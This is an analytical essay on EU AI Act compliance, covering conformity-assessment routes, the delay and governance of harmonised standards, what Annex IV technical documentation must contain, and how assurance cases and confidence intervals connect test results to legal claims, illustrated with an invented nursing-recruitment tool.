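For most Annex III systems, including those used in employment, education and credit scoring, Article 43(2) prescribes internal assessment whether or not the provider follows standards. The maker of a ranking tool can therefore design its own bias test, judge the result and sell the tool without showing either to a notified body. Following a harmonised standard would give it a presumption of conformity if an authority asked questions later. That may be very useful to a small firm without a statistician, but a large developer with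 its own evaluation team might reasonably prefer a method that suits its product better.

The arrangement lets a company replace the test in the standard with a worse one as easily as with a better one. Nobody outside the company has to see the test before release, so outsiders may learn which it used only after the tool has rejected many applicants.

Biometric systems include those that identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive traits or infer their emotions. Under Article 43(1), their providers may choose internal assessment only if they have applied harmonised standards or, where available, common specifications. A provider who applies only part of a standard must go to a notified body. If the Commission has published a standard with a restriction, the provider needs a notified body for the restricted part.

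No provider of a biometric system could have met this condition in late October 2026, because it concerns the requirements in Section 2 and the only standard published by then, EN 18286, deals with Article 17. Unless more standards or common specifications are published, all these providers will need an outside assessment when the rules begin to apply in December 2027, however good their tests are.

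Some older product laws let manufacturers avoid third-party assessment if they follow harmonised standards. Toy law, for example, allows a company to assess its own toy if it has applied standards covering all the relevant safety requirements. Suppose the company adds AI that brakes a ride-on car before it hits something, and that this makes the car high-risk. Under the amended Article 43(3), the company may still assess the car itself only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the requirements in Section 2.

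The same paragraph provides that a product's high-risk classification doesn't affect the manufacturer's choice of procedure. The most sensible reading that reconciles the two rules is that a manufacturer doesn't have to use a third party just because a product contains AI, but one who relies on standards to avoid a third party needs standards for the AI as well as for the rest of the product. The preamble supports this reading, since it refers to manufacturers who rely on harmonised standards to comply with both the product law and the AI Act.

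The rules are less clear when a product meets the cybersecurity requirement through the Cyber Resilience Act and follows AI standards for everything else. Article 42(3) treats the product as compliant, but Article 43(3) requires standards or common specifications covering *all* the requirements. A strict authority could insist on third-party assessment because one requirement lacks a standard. That would be an odd result, and the Commission could prevent it with a short clarification.

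The rules for biometrics and products are sensible, because a second opinion is more useful when no accepted standard exists or the provider has not followed one. But they also apply extra scrutiny to tests that differ from the standard because they are better. A company that improves on a standard could run its own test alongside the standard one and keep the presumption of conformity. If it replaced the standard test, it would have to pay for an outside assessment.

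### Delay

CEN and CENELEC were supposed to deliver the standards by April 2025. The European Parliament records that they missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first reference appeared about 14 months after the second deadline.

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, an article on a constitutional law blog, that the resulting postponement of the high-risk requirements was largely cosmetic and only gave the EU more time. She objects more broadly that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which a delay doesn't change. Extra time does help with standards, since a missing standard may only need longer to write. But the new dates are fixed and won't move automatically if JTC 21 is late again.

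CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that the two organisations' technical boards adopted an "exceptional package of measures" in October 2025 to speed up work on the main AI standards. A year later, only one reference has been published, though work on the other standards may be well advanced.

Providers will feel the effects before the final deadline. A company that wants to release a medical program in 2028 may have to collect its test images in 2027 and needs to know by then which groups of patients to include. A standard published after the images are collected could still help with the analysis but may come too late to fix the sample. Some of the first assessments will therefore probably rest on providers' own methods, even if every standard arrives before the rules apply.

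### Who writes the rules

The second criticism concerns who makes the decisions. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained to the Ombudsman about how the Commission supervises JTC 21. It argued that large technology companies dominate the committee and that the public can't see who its experts work for or read its minutes. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests.

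The complaint also concerns who makes value judgments. When the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened her inquiry, she wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical ones. A limit on how much more often a ranking tool may reject qualified women than qualified men would be such a choice. If JTC 21 puts that limit in a standard, a committee of experts decides it in meetings whose minutes outsiders can't read, without the public debate among elected politicians that it would have had as part of the Act.

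At first, in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission pointed to the standards organisations' own code of conduct as a guarantee of transparency. The Ombudsman noted that the Commission had also denied responsibility for the content of the standards and how the organisations produce them. She found this hard to reconcile with the 2016 judgment in *James Elliott Construction*, in which the Court of Justice held that the Commission must monitor the work in detail.

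The European Commission was more forthcoming in its reply of February 2026. It accepted a "central role" before, during and after the drafting, and pointed to its own assessment of the finished standards and the possibility of formal objections. It also defended the presence of industry, because companies have much of the technical knowledge and are the main users of the standards. It argued that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21 would exclude any company that provides AI systems, and the committee would lose expertise it needs.

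That last point is a convincing argument against excluding companies, but it is a poor reason not to name them, because an expert can contribute just as much knowledge when the public knows who is paying for it.

On the balance of interests, the Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire, according to which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts make up more than half of JTC 21. This doesn't settle the dispute, because the results are on a closed online platform, the Commission has no official statistics, and the number of experts is only a rough measure of influence. The "independent" experts might also include consultants with corporate clients, and the complainant wanted to know whether they did.

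There is better evidence that outsiders have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The trade unions lead the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU helps fund all three. But the Commission acknowledges that such organisations struggle with the length and cost of the work, and a company that can pay several experts to attend for years has an advantage.

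The hardest question is public access to the documents behind a standard. The Commission argues that a draft has no legal effect, so the 2024 ruling doesn't cover drafts, minutes or agendas, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, points out that the Court has not decided whether the public interest could also require disclosing these documents.

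The Commission may be right about the law as it stands, but people can influence a standard most easily while it is still a draft. The public enquiry gives them one chance to comment, but by then the committee has already negotiated the text, and without the minutes they may not know which alternatives it rejected. The lack of minutes could also cause problems for an assessor later. If a standard sets a limit of 5% on some error, the assessor can't tell from the number alone whether the experts had evidence for it or settled on it as a compromise.

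The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Anjinho found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards organisations to account, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it is working to involve civil society more. She also made suggestions and encouraged the Commission to use its means to get the organisations to open up their procedures.

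The decision largely vindicates the Commission's supervision of the finished standards but leaves it to address the secrecy of the drafting. The Commission may soon have stronger means to do so, as it has proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 law on European standardisation. Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal on behalf of the think tank OpenForum Europe in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*. Parliament and the member states could use the negotiations to add disclosure duties to the law, though probably too late for most of the first AI standards.

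## What must the technical documentation contain when the provider chose the test method?

A provider who chooses its own test must explain it in the technical documentation, the file that Article 11 requires for every high-risk system. The provider must complete this file before release and keep it up to date. The file must demonstrate that the system meets the requirements in Section 2 and give authorities and notified bodies the information they need to assess this, in "clear and comprehensive form". A provider whose system meets the requirements still breaches Article 11 if the file doesn't give them that information.

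The technical documentation is just as central in the internal procedure in Annex VI, where the provider examines it and decides, without an outside assessor, whether the system complies. The reviewers may be colleagues of the people who wrote the documentation, so they may not notice when it omits something that everyone in the company already knows.

### The nine points of Annex IV

Annex IV, which Osborne Clarke reproduce in their copy of the amended Act, lists the minimum contents:

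| Point | Contents | Use to someone judging the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General description | Intended purpose, version, hardware and software, instructions for use | Shows what the tests should have covered |
| 2. Development | Design choices and trade-offs, data, human oversight, cybersecurity, test procedures and reports | Contains the test evidence |
| 3. Functioning and control | Expected accuracy, overall and for particular groups; limitations; foreseeable unintended outcomes | Shows what performance the provider promises |
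| 4. Metrics | Why the performance metrics suit this system | Gives the reasons for the choice of measure |
| 5. Risk management | The system required by Article 9 | Shows which risks the tests had to address |
| 6. Changes | Relevant changes during the system's life | Shows whether old results still apply |
| 7. Standards | Harmonised standards applied, or the solutions used instead | Explains the provider's own method |
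| 8. Declaration | A copy of the EU declaration of conformity | Identifies who takes responsibility |
| 9. Monitoring | How the provider will evaluate performance after release | Shows how the provider will notice later faults |

Comparing the points can reveal faults before anyone runs a test. If point 1 describes a tool that hospitals use to rank job applicants, and the test data in point 2 are all CVs of office workers, the test doesn't match the intended purpose. If the provider lists a risk under point 5 and no test under point 2 deals with it, the assessor can ask about the missing test.

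AESIA's *Technical documentation guideline* (2025) goes through Annex IV line by line. The Spanish agency wrote this non-binding guide for a sandbox pilot, before the July 2026 amendment. It is still useful because Annex IV is often very brief.

### Test procedures and signed reports

Point 2(g) requires the provider to describe its validation and testing procedures, the main characteristics of the data, and the metrics for accuracy, robustness and possible discrimination. The provider must also include test logs and "all test reports", dated and signed by the people responsible.

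AESIA recommends that every test record include the date, the versions of the data and the system, the results and the signature. The version numbers matter because a company may test a system in March and release a revised one in June. The agency also wants providers to document tests of the software around the model. A ranking tool with an excellent model can still rank applicants badly if another component drops the last page of every long CV.

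Article 9(8) requires the provider to set the pass mark before the test, but these five items don't include the date on which the provider set it, and Annex IV doesn't explicitly require proof of the timing. A careful provider would therefore add a dated record of the pass mark.

An entry for the melanoma program that only asserts compliance might read: "We tested the program thoroughly on a large and diverse set of images, and it exceeded its accuracy target." An assessor can't check this, because it contains no number, date, dataset or version. A better entry might read:

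> On 10 January we set the minimum recall at 95%. On 14 March we ran version 2.3 of the program on version 4 of our test set, which contains photographs of 1,000 melanomas and 20,000 harmless moles from six hospitals that supplied no training data. The program found 970 melanomas (97%, with a 95% confidence interval of 96% to 98%) and raised 1,000 false alarms. Of the 100 melanomas on dark skin, it found 88 (88%, interval 80% to 93%). The log is attached. Signed, the head of clinical testing.

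The better entry is more awkward for the provider because it shows that the program falls short of 95% for patients with dark skin. An assessor can then ask whether the minimum applied to each group and whether the instructions warn doctors. Providers have a reason to be vague, since they could describe the same program with the vague entry. Point 3 limits this by requiring them to state the degree of accuracy for the specific groups on which they intend the system to be used.

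The word "all" in "all test reports" may matter, because the Act sets no limit on retries. If "all" includes reports of failed tests, which is the natural reading, an assessor can see that a program passed only on the twentieth attempt and ask whether the test data were still independent. A provider could get around this by writing a formal report only when a test succeeds. The test logs are a partial safeguard if the provider keeps them for every run.

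### Why the metrics suit the system

Point 4 requires "a description of the appropriateness of the performance metrics for the specific AI system". The word "specific" rules out a general defence of a popular metric. If the provider of a ranking tool writes only that "accuracy is the standard metric in our industry", it has not explained why accuracy suits that tool.

Suppose the tool picks 20 people from 200 applicants. To make the entry checkable, the provider could write that it measures the share of well-qualified applicants who reach the top 20, because recruiters rarely look further down the list. It could add that two experienced recruiters independently judged who was well qualified, and that it did not rely on past hiring decisions because they might reflect prejudice. The provider should also state that the metric ignores the order within the top 20.

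An assessor can test each of these reasons. If the two recruiters often disagreed, the "right answers" are unreliable. If recruiters in practice interview only the first five people, the order matters a great deal and the provider has measured the wrong thing.

The choice of a fairness measure needs the same kind of explanation. AESIA lists six possible measures, including the difference in selection rates between groups and the difference in "equal opportunity", which compares selection rates only among people who deserved to be selected. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, and 40 of the women and 60 of the men are well qualified. If the tool selects 90% of the well-qualified people in each group and nobody else, it selects 36 women and 54 men. The difference in selection rates is then 18 percentage points, but the difference in equal opportunity is zero.

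A provider that reports only the gap of zero should explain why it trusts the judgement that fewer of the women were well qualified. If the people who judged them marked candidates down for career breaks, the tool could repeat that prejudice and still show a gap of zero. Reporting both gaps would take almost no extra work and would make the problem easier to spot.

The provider must justify its fairness measure somewhere in the file, even if point 4 doesn't require it, because Article 11 requires the file to demonstrate compliance with all of Section 2. A provider could read point 4 as excluding fairness measures, since it refers to "performance" metrics and the Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose.

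Point 4 also concerns the choice of metric rather than the pass mark. The reasons for accepting 95% rather than 98% fit better under point 5, on risk management, or point 2(b), which requires the provider to describe any trade-offs made to meet the requirements. AESIA gives the example of a system that decides on social aid. Its provider accepts slightly more wrongly approved applications to reduce the risk of refusing a family that qualifies, and records this choice with its reasons and consequences. An assessor may disagree with the choice but can see that it was deliberate.

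### The description that takes the place of a standard

Under point 7, the provider lists the harmonised standards it applied in full or in part. If it applied none, it must describe in detail the solutions it used to meet the requirements, including any other standards and technical specifications. Unless more harmonised standards appear soon, this description will be a large part of the first files.

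Applying EN 18286, the harmonised standard on quality management, should not excuse a provider from describing its solutions for accuracy or bias. The provider might argue that the wording exempts it because it has applied a harmonised standard, but a file without that description could hardly demonstrate compliance. Article 17(1)(e) separately requires the quality management system to set out the means of compliance wherever harmonised standards don't cover all the relevant requirements.

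An entry is poor if it only lists respected documents, such as "We follow best practice and comply with ISO/IEC TR 24027 on bias." "TR" means "technical report", a type of ISO publication that gives information but sets no requirements. A provider therefore cannot comply with it, and the claim shows only that someone at the company knows of the document.

The provider can make an entry checkable by addressing the legal requirements one by one. For the duty to examine data for bias, the maker of the ranking tool could state which groups it compared, which measure it used, how large a gap it accepted and why, and where the signed report is. If the method came from a technical report, the maker could name the part it used and explain any departures. The assessor can then decide whether the method is good enough for Article 10, whatever its origin.

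AESIA's advice on point 7 is less demanding. The agency tells sandbox participants to include the measures from its guides for as long as no harmonised standards exist. This is a reasonable start for a company that has no method of its own, but the company still needs to explain why a measure copied from a general guide suits its particular system.

### The test plan, the declaration and the ten-year rule

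Article 17(1)(d) in effect requires a test plan, which lets a reader check whether the reports in the technical documentation are complete. If the plan calls for a bias test every month during a year of development and the documentation contains two reports, either ten tests never took place or ten reports are missing.

Point 8 adds a copy of the EU declaration of conformity. The provider uses it to identify the system, state that the system complies with the Act and accept sole responsibility for the declaration. A named person signs it. The declaration must cite the harmonised standards or common specifications the provider relied on, but it contains no test results. If it cites only EN 18286, a buyer can infer that the provider used its own method to test accuracy and bias. Providers must upload the declaration, but not the technical documentation, when they register a system in the EU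 database.

Under Article 18, the provider must keep the technical documentation, the quality management documents, any decisions by a notified body and the declaration available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. The provider of a tool released in 2028 could therefore delete the file in 2038, even if an employer were still using the tool to rank applicants.

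The list in Article 18 doesn't include the test data, and Annex IV requires only information about the data and their main characteristics, not the data themselves. The provider must also eventually delete any sensitive personal data it used to look for bias. The report should therefore include the number of people in each group and how many of them the tool selected. An assessor could then recalculate the gap between groups years later, but couldn't check whether the original labels were right.

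A start-up may close before the end of the ten years for which the documents must be kept. The Act lets each member state decide how the documents remain available if a provider goes bankrupt or closes. AESIA describes a fictional provider that deposits the access details for its backup copy with a notary for ten years, which could work even if all the company's staff have left.

### Evidence from suppliers

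Many providers build on a model that another company trained, and they may not know what data it was trained on or how it fails. Annex IV requires them to describe how they used, integrated or modified such a model. AESIA recommends that they also record the model's version, why they chose it, how they addressed its drawbacks, and whether its developer prepared it for high-risk use.

Article 25(4) requires the provider and each supplier to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. The amended paragraph expressly includes suppliers of AI models. Free and open-source tools and components are exempt, but general-purpose models are not, even under an open licence. It is hard to see how this requirement will work for a model that anyone can download without contacting its developer.

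A company that turns someone else's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, for example by adapting a general chatbot to rank applicants, becomes the provider. The European Parliament and Council's 2026 amendment specifies that the original provider must give the company technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and targeted access for testing and validation. The original provider does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use may be enough, and the new provider would then have to base its technical documentation largely on its own tests.

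Makers of general-purpose models already have separate duties, including a duty to pass certain information on to companies that build on their models. Heaton (2026) welcomes this duty in *The AI Act questions you can now ask your supplier*, a consultant's article for small businesses. The information helps with the description under point 2(a), but the provider still has to test the finished tool, because general information about a model can't show how well the tool ranks nurses in Helsinki.

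The Act allows the AI Office to recommend voluntary contract terms for suppliers and providers, and the Commission plans guidance on responsibilities along the supply chain, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Such terms would be most useful to small providers, who have little power to negotiate with a large model developer. Ideally, the terms would require suppliers to announce new versions of a model, since a test report on one version may not hold for the next.

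### Sandbox reports and cybersecurity certificates

A provider that took part in a regulatory sandbox can add evidence from a public authority. Under Article 57(7), the authority writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons and, on request, gives written proof of what the provider successfully completed. Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take these documents "positively into account" to speed up the assessment to a reasonable extent. This is rightly weaker than a presumption of conformity, because the provider may have changed the system since it left the sandbox.

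AESIA (2025) reports that twelve high-risk systems from six sectors, including employment, biometrics and healthcare products, went through simulated conformity assessments in the Spanish pilot. The companies practised compiling a file, but they couldn't find out whether a notified body would have accepted the result, because no notified bodies for the Act existed at the time.

For cybersecurity, outside evidence can have more legal weight. Under Article 42(2), a certificate from a recognised scheme under the EU's Cybersecurity Act gives a presumption of conformity with the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15, as far as the certificate covers it. The route through the Cyber Resilience Act has the same limit. The provider should therefore state which attacks its certificate or declaration covers. A certificate for secure logins and encryption, for example, might not cover tampering with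 training data.

### The simplified form for smaller companies

Small and medium-sized companies may provide the Annex IV information in a simplified manner, and the July 2026 amendment extended this option to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees and meet certain financial limits. To do so, they must use a form that the Commission is to draw up. Article 11 sets no deadline for the form, and the Commission had apparently not published it by early December 2026. Until it does, a start-up has to prepare for the full Annex IV list.

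Notified bodies must accept the form for conformity assessments. Presumably, they can't reject a file for using the short format, but they don't have to find its contents convincing. The smaller company still has to demonstrate compliance, and a notified body can ask for more evidence. Most Annex III systems don't go to a notified body, and Article 11 doesn't expressly oblige market surveillance authorities to accept the form.

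A good form would shorten the description of hardware and interfaces but keep the test evidence nearly intact, because a bad ranking tool from a small provider can harm as many applicants as one from a large provider.

### Is the file just paperwork?

Companies complain that the Act makes them produce documents instead of better systems. The European Parliament and Council write in the preamble to their amendment that the burden has been heavier than expected, and the European Commission warned in its 2025 proposal that compliance costs could rise significantly. But all three institutions blame delays, above all in the standards, so neither statement is evidence that Annex IV itself requires too much.

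AESIA's guideline gives better support for the complaint. Where Annex IV requires the provider's name, the agency also asks for the roles and qualifications of the people who developed the system. It asks whether a connection to other hardware uses USB or coaxial cable. On point 4, the reasons for the metrics, the guideline has one sentence, which refers readers to the agency's separate guides on accuracy and robustness. A company that follows this advice could spend far more time on details that are easy to write down than on justifying its metrics, even though the choice of metrics decides whether its test was any good.

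Checklists can make this worse, because a provider can tick the box for a bias test however poor the test was. AESIA offers a checklist for each of twelve requirements, and its *Checklist manual for requirements guidelines* describes them as a way to diagnose compliance and measure progress. They are useful for finding missing documents.

People need the technical documentation when something goes wrong. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind a stack of boxes, so the emergency brake never engages. Nobody can establish whether the sensors or the training data were at fault, because there is no record. Technical documentation alone wouldn't reveal what happened that day, but it could show whether the manufacturer had ever tested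 the brake with a half-hidden person. The driver would probably need an authority's help to find this out, since Article 11 makes the documentation available to authorities and notified bodies rather than to workers.

Much of the documentation's length also comes from the provider's freedom to choose its method. The provider has to explain what it measured, why, and on whom, whereas it could report the result of a legally prescribed test on a page. Providers should eventually be able to replace some of these explanations with a reference to a harmonised standard.

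The complaint is therefore fair for some of the descriptive material, but much weaker for the test reports, the reasons for choosing the metrics and the description of the provider's own method. The greater danger is that companies will write these parts badly, because a provider who doubts that any outsider will ever ask for the file has little reason to mention the 12 missed melanomas on dark skin.

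## How does a provider argue from test results to compliance?

A test report shows how an AI system performed on a particular set of cases. The Act requires something broader, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy when people use the system for its intended purpose. The provider therefore has to explain why the result is good enough to support the legal conclusion. The Act doesn't prescribe a form for this explanation, but engineers in safety-critical industries have long used a form called the assurance case.

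### From an article to a check

Take an invented tool that screens applications for nursing jobs in Finland. It rejects applicants whose scores are too low, and recruiters choose among the rest. For Article 14, on human oversight, the company that makes the tool could get from the law to evidence in five steps:

1. **Split the article into parts that someone can check.** Recruiters must be able to see whom the tool rejected, reverse a rejection and notice when one is wrong.
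2. **Choose a control or a test for each part.** A colleague can see by inspection whether the program lists rejected applicants and has a button to restore them. Finding out whether recruiters notice mistakes takes an experiment.
3. **Set the criterion.** The company decides beforehand that recruiters must catch at least 80% of the wrong rejections.
4. **Run the check.** Twenty recruiters each review 50 rejections, ten of which the company knows to be wrong.
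5. **State what the result supports and what it leaves open.** The recruiters catch 180 of the 200 wrong rejections (90%). This supports the claim for people who review 50 cases at a time, but it doesn't show how they would do with 500.

A popular test from the research literature may not give a company the evidence it needs in step 2. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that machine-learning researchers mostly evaluate models to compare them with one another, while a high-risk use calls for evidence about performance in that use. For example, a company could learn that its model beats five others and still not know how many good nurses the model rejects.

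### A ready-made mapping

Splitting up every article is a lot of work, and two companies may do it differently. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) offer a general mapping that any provider can start from, and they have begun to try it on an automotive system.

The researchers sort the Act's obligations into eleven groups. Seven follow the ethics principles of an EU expert group, such as human oversight, transparency and fairness. The other four are quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. The researchers divide these groups into 48 sub-requirements and attach 66 checks drawn from ISO standards, data protection law, an auditors' manual and other sources.

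Each check is either a control, which examines procedures, documents and safeguards, or a test, which measures how the system behaves. It also has one or more targets: the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product. Three of the 66 checks look like this, with a last column added to show what remains open:

| Sub-requirement | Check | Type | Target | What the provider still has to decide |
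|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and uncertainty | Whether the model's confidence scores match its performance | Test | Model | How close the match must be |
| Fairness in algorithms | Whether the provider applies fairness metrics across protected groups | Test | Data, model, processes | Which metric, and how large a gap to accept |
| Compliance evidence mapping | Whether a structured overview shows how the provider meets Annex IV and Article 17 | Control | Processes | Whether the evidence behind each entry is strong enough |

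The mapping makes gaps easy to find. If the nursing company has nothing to enter under "drift detection", for example, it has no evidence about what happens when the applications start to change. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) says standards should require tables that link each piece of evidence to a legal provision, so that an assessor can follow the file without the provider's help.

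The mapping is less helpful with measurement. Of the 66 checks, 53 are controls and only 13 are tests, and none has a pass mark. Some of the controls would be more convincing as tests. For example, Buscemi and colleagues use a control to check whether operators can supervise the system, but an inspection can't show whether recruiters catch wrong rejections.

The only check under "accuracy and uncertainty" concerns calibration. When a well-calibrated program reports 70% confidence, for example, it is right about 70% of the time. Calibration is different from accuracy. If 60% of applicants are qualified, a program that gives every applicant a 60% chance of being qualified is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them. The mapping includes performance results only under technical documentation, as evidence for the provider to compile.

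Other checks, such as those on energy use and an independent ethics committee, go beyond the requirements in Section 2. Buscemi and colleagues don't present the mapping as binding or complete, and a provider would be wise to treat it as a starting point.

### What an assurance case contains

A mapping shows which evidence belongs to which requirement. An **assurance case** adds an explanation of why that evidence is sufficient. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is that a system is safe.

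The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and carmakers, hospitals and others later adopted them (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). According to *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), a key innovation came in the 1970s, when safety cases first had to include an argument for why the design, checks and tests together make a system safe. In the 1990s, engineers began to lay out this argument as a structure of claims supported by evidence.

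An assurance case for the nursing tool would have these elements:

- **Claim:** a statement that is either true or false, such as "the tool wrongly rejects at most 5% of the qualified nurses who apply to Finnish hospitals".
- **Evidence:** the facts that support the claim, here a signed test report.
- **Argument:** the reason why the evidence supports the claim. The people in the test were a random sample of nurses who apply to Finnish hospitals, so the error rate among them is a good guide to the rate in use.
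- **Assumptions:** what else has to be true. The people who judged which applicants were qualified must have judged correctly, and the company must sell the version that it tested.
- **Defeaters:** reasons why the argument might fail.

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two kinds of defeater. An *undercutting* defeater weakens the link between evidence and claim. For example, if all the test applicants had applied to one hospital in Helsinki, the test result might be correct and still be weak evidence about hospitals in Lapland. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a hospital finding that the tool had rejected 12 of the 100 qualified nurses who applied there.

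Bloomfield and Rushby also want the conclusion of each step in the argument to be true whenever everything supporting it is true. For example, a provider might argue that a test process is sound because the method of judging the outcomes is sound, the procedure is sound and the tested software is the real software. This follows only if nothing else could spoil the test, so Bloomfield and Rushby would write that condition down as a further claim, which needs its own evidence. Someone at the nursing company would then have to ask what else could go wrong, and might discover that some test applicants were also in the training data.

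Few arguments start out this tight. Bloomfield and Rushby accept gaps early in development but suggest marking each one with an unsupported claim that amounts to "something is missing here", so that nobody forgets it.

### What recent work on AI has added

Safety cases for aircraft or reactors rely on precise specifications and well-understood parts. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this approach suits AI badly and proposes reusable templates for the problems that result. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and the supplier of a model may change it without telling the companies that build on it. Such a change could suddenly make an assurance case for the nursing tool out of date.

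When there are no reliable right answers to test a system against, as in hiring, providers often argue by comparison, for example that the tool wrongly rejects fewer nurses than human recruiters do. Lee and colleagues note that such arguments are weak because nobody ever formally certified the existing method. If recruiters have always been unfair to nurses who trained abroad, a tool that is no worse than the recruiters can still be unlawful.

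Other researchers have used assurance cases for claims that are not about safety, which is useful because the Act also protects fundamental rights. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) applies the method to the accuracy of an AI-enabled model of British airspace, and *Fair by design* (2024) applies it to fairness. Both papers use the open-source tool Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance.

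Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have also taken up safety cases, and Feakins and colleagues think much of this work uses the name but not the method. They object that it mostly tries to show that a finished model doesn't do dangerous things in tests. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and test flights are only part of the case for its safety. This criticism also fits the AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 9*, the official text of the risk management rules, requires providers to first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. A case for the nursing tool should therefore cover design decisions, such as whether the model sees the country where a nurse trained, as well as test scores.

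Bisconti and Galisai recommend that providers use assurance cases to show compliance with the AI Act. They argue that nobody can yet explain the inner workings of many models well enough to prove them safe, so the proof has to come from tests, statistics and a structured argument. The provider would update the case whenever it retrains the model or the conditions of use change. They add that assessors will need a common template and vocabulary to challenge such arguments properly.

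### A worked example

Suppose the nursing company decides before its test that the tool may wrongly reject at most 5% of qualified applicants overall and at most 7% in any group (all the figures are invented). One reason to set more than one limit is that Article 9(5) requires the remaining risk to be acceptable for each hazard as well as for the system as a whole.

The company also has to decide what "at most 5%" means when it can test only a sample. To guard against a lucky sample, it requires the upper end of a 95% confidence interval to be no higher than 5%. If the company repeated the test many times with new applicants, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. A tool whose true rate was just over 5% would pass about one test in 40.

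The company uses the Wilson interval, which NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, presents as suitable for almost any sample size and rate. If p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 (the value for 95%), the two ends of the interval are:

**[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)**

Two experienced recruiters independently judge which applicants in the test set are qualified, and the company runs the tool on the 2,000 nurses whom both consider qualified:

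| Qualified applicants | Wrong rejections | Observed rate | 95% interval | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80 of 2,000 | 4.0% | 3.2% to 4.95% | 5% | Narrow pass |
| Trained abroad | 9 of 150 | 6.0% | 3.2% to 11.0% | 7% | Not settled |

The tool barely passes overall, because an 81st wrong rejection would have pushed the upper end just above 5%. For nurses who trained abroad, the true rate could plausibly be half the limit or well over it, so neither the company nor a critic can say whether the tool meets the group criterion.

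The company could have foreseen this problem. With only 150 cases, 4 or fewer wrong rejections would have met the group criterion, 17 or more would have shown a breach, and any number from 5 to 16 would have been inconclusive.

**How many cases would be enough?** The upper end of a Wilson interval, u, is the rate that satisfies u − p̂ = z √( u(1 − u)/n ). Solving for n gives the number of cases needed to bring the upper end down to a chosen limit:

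**n = z² · u(1 − u) / (u − p̂)²**

For a limit of 7% and an observed rate of 6%, the test needs 3.84 × 0.07 × 0.93 / 0.01², or about 2,500 cases. Even with that many, a tool whose true rate is 6% will fail a new test about half the time, because its observed rate will come out above 6%.

The distance between the observed rate and the limit matters so much because the formula squares it. If the company improved the tool until the observed rate for this group was 4%, about 280 cases would be enough. Improving the tool may therefore be cheaper than finding 2,500 qualified nurses who trained abroad.

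**How much do the 150 cases prove?** Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how much better the evidence fits the claim than its opposite, an idea they trace to the Second World War codebreakers Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Nine wrong rejections in 150 cases are only about 1.6 times as likely at a true rate of 6%, which is within the limit, as at 8%, which exceeds it. If the company found 150 wrong rejections in 2,500 cases, the observed rate would still be 6%, but the result would be about 1,600 times as likely at a true rate of 6% as at 8%. Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually insist on calculating such figures and think a rough judgement of low, medium or high is often enough.

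A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error. Suppose the two recruiters overlooked 40 qualified nurses because they didn't recognise foreign diplomas, and the tool rejected the same 40. The true count would then be 120 wrong rejections among 2,040 qualified nurses, or 5.9%, and the tool would fail the overall criterion. This error can't be detected from the original figures, so the assurance case should list the recruiters' reliability as an assumption and support it with its own evidence.

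Passing both criteria also wouldn't show that the tool treats the groups equally. It wrongly rejected 71 of the 1,850 nurses who trained in Finland (3.8%), compared with 6.0% of those who trained abroad. The sample is too small to tell whether that gap is real, but the two limits would allow a real gap of this size. The company needs to justify separately why it chose limits that allow this.

The technical documentation should show the unsettled result as clearly as the pass:

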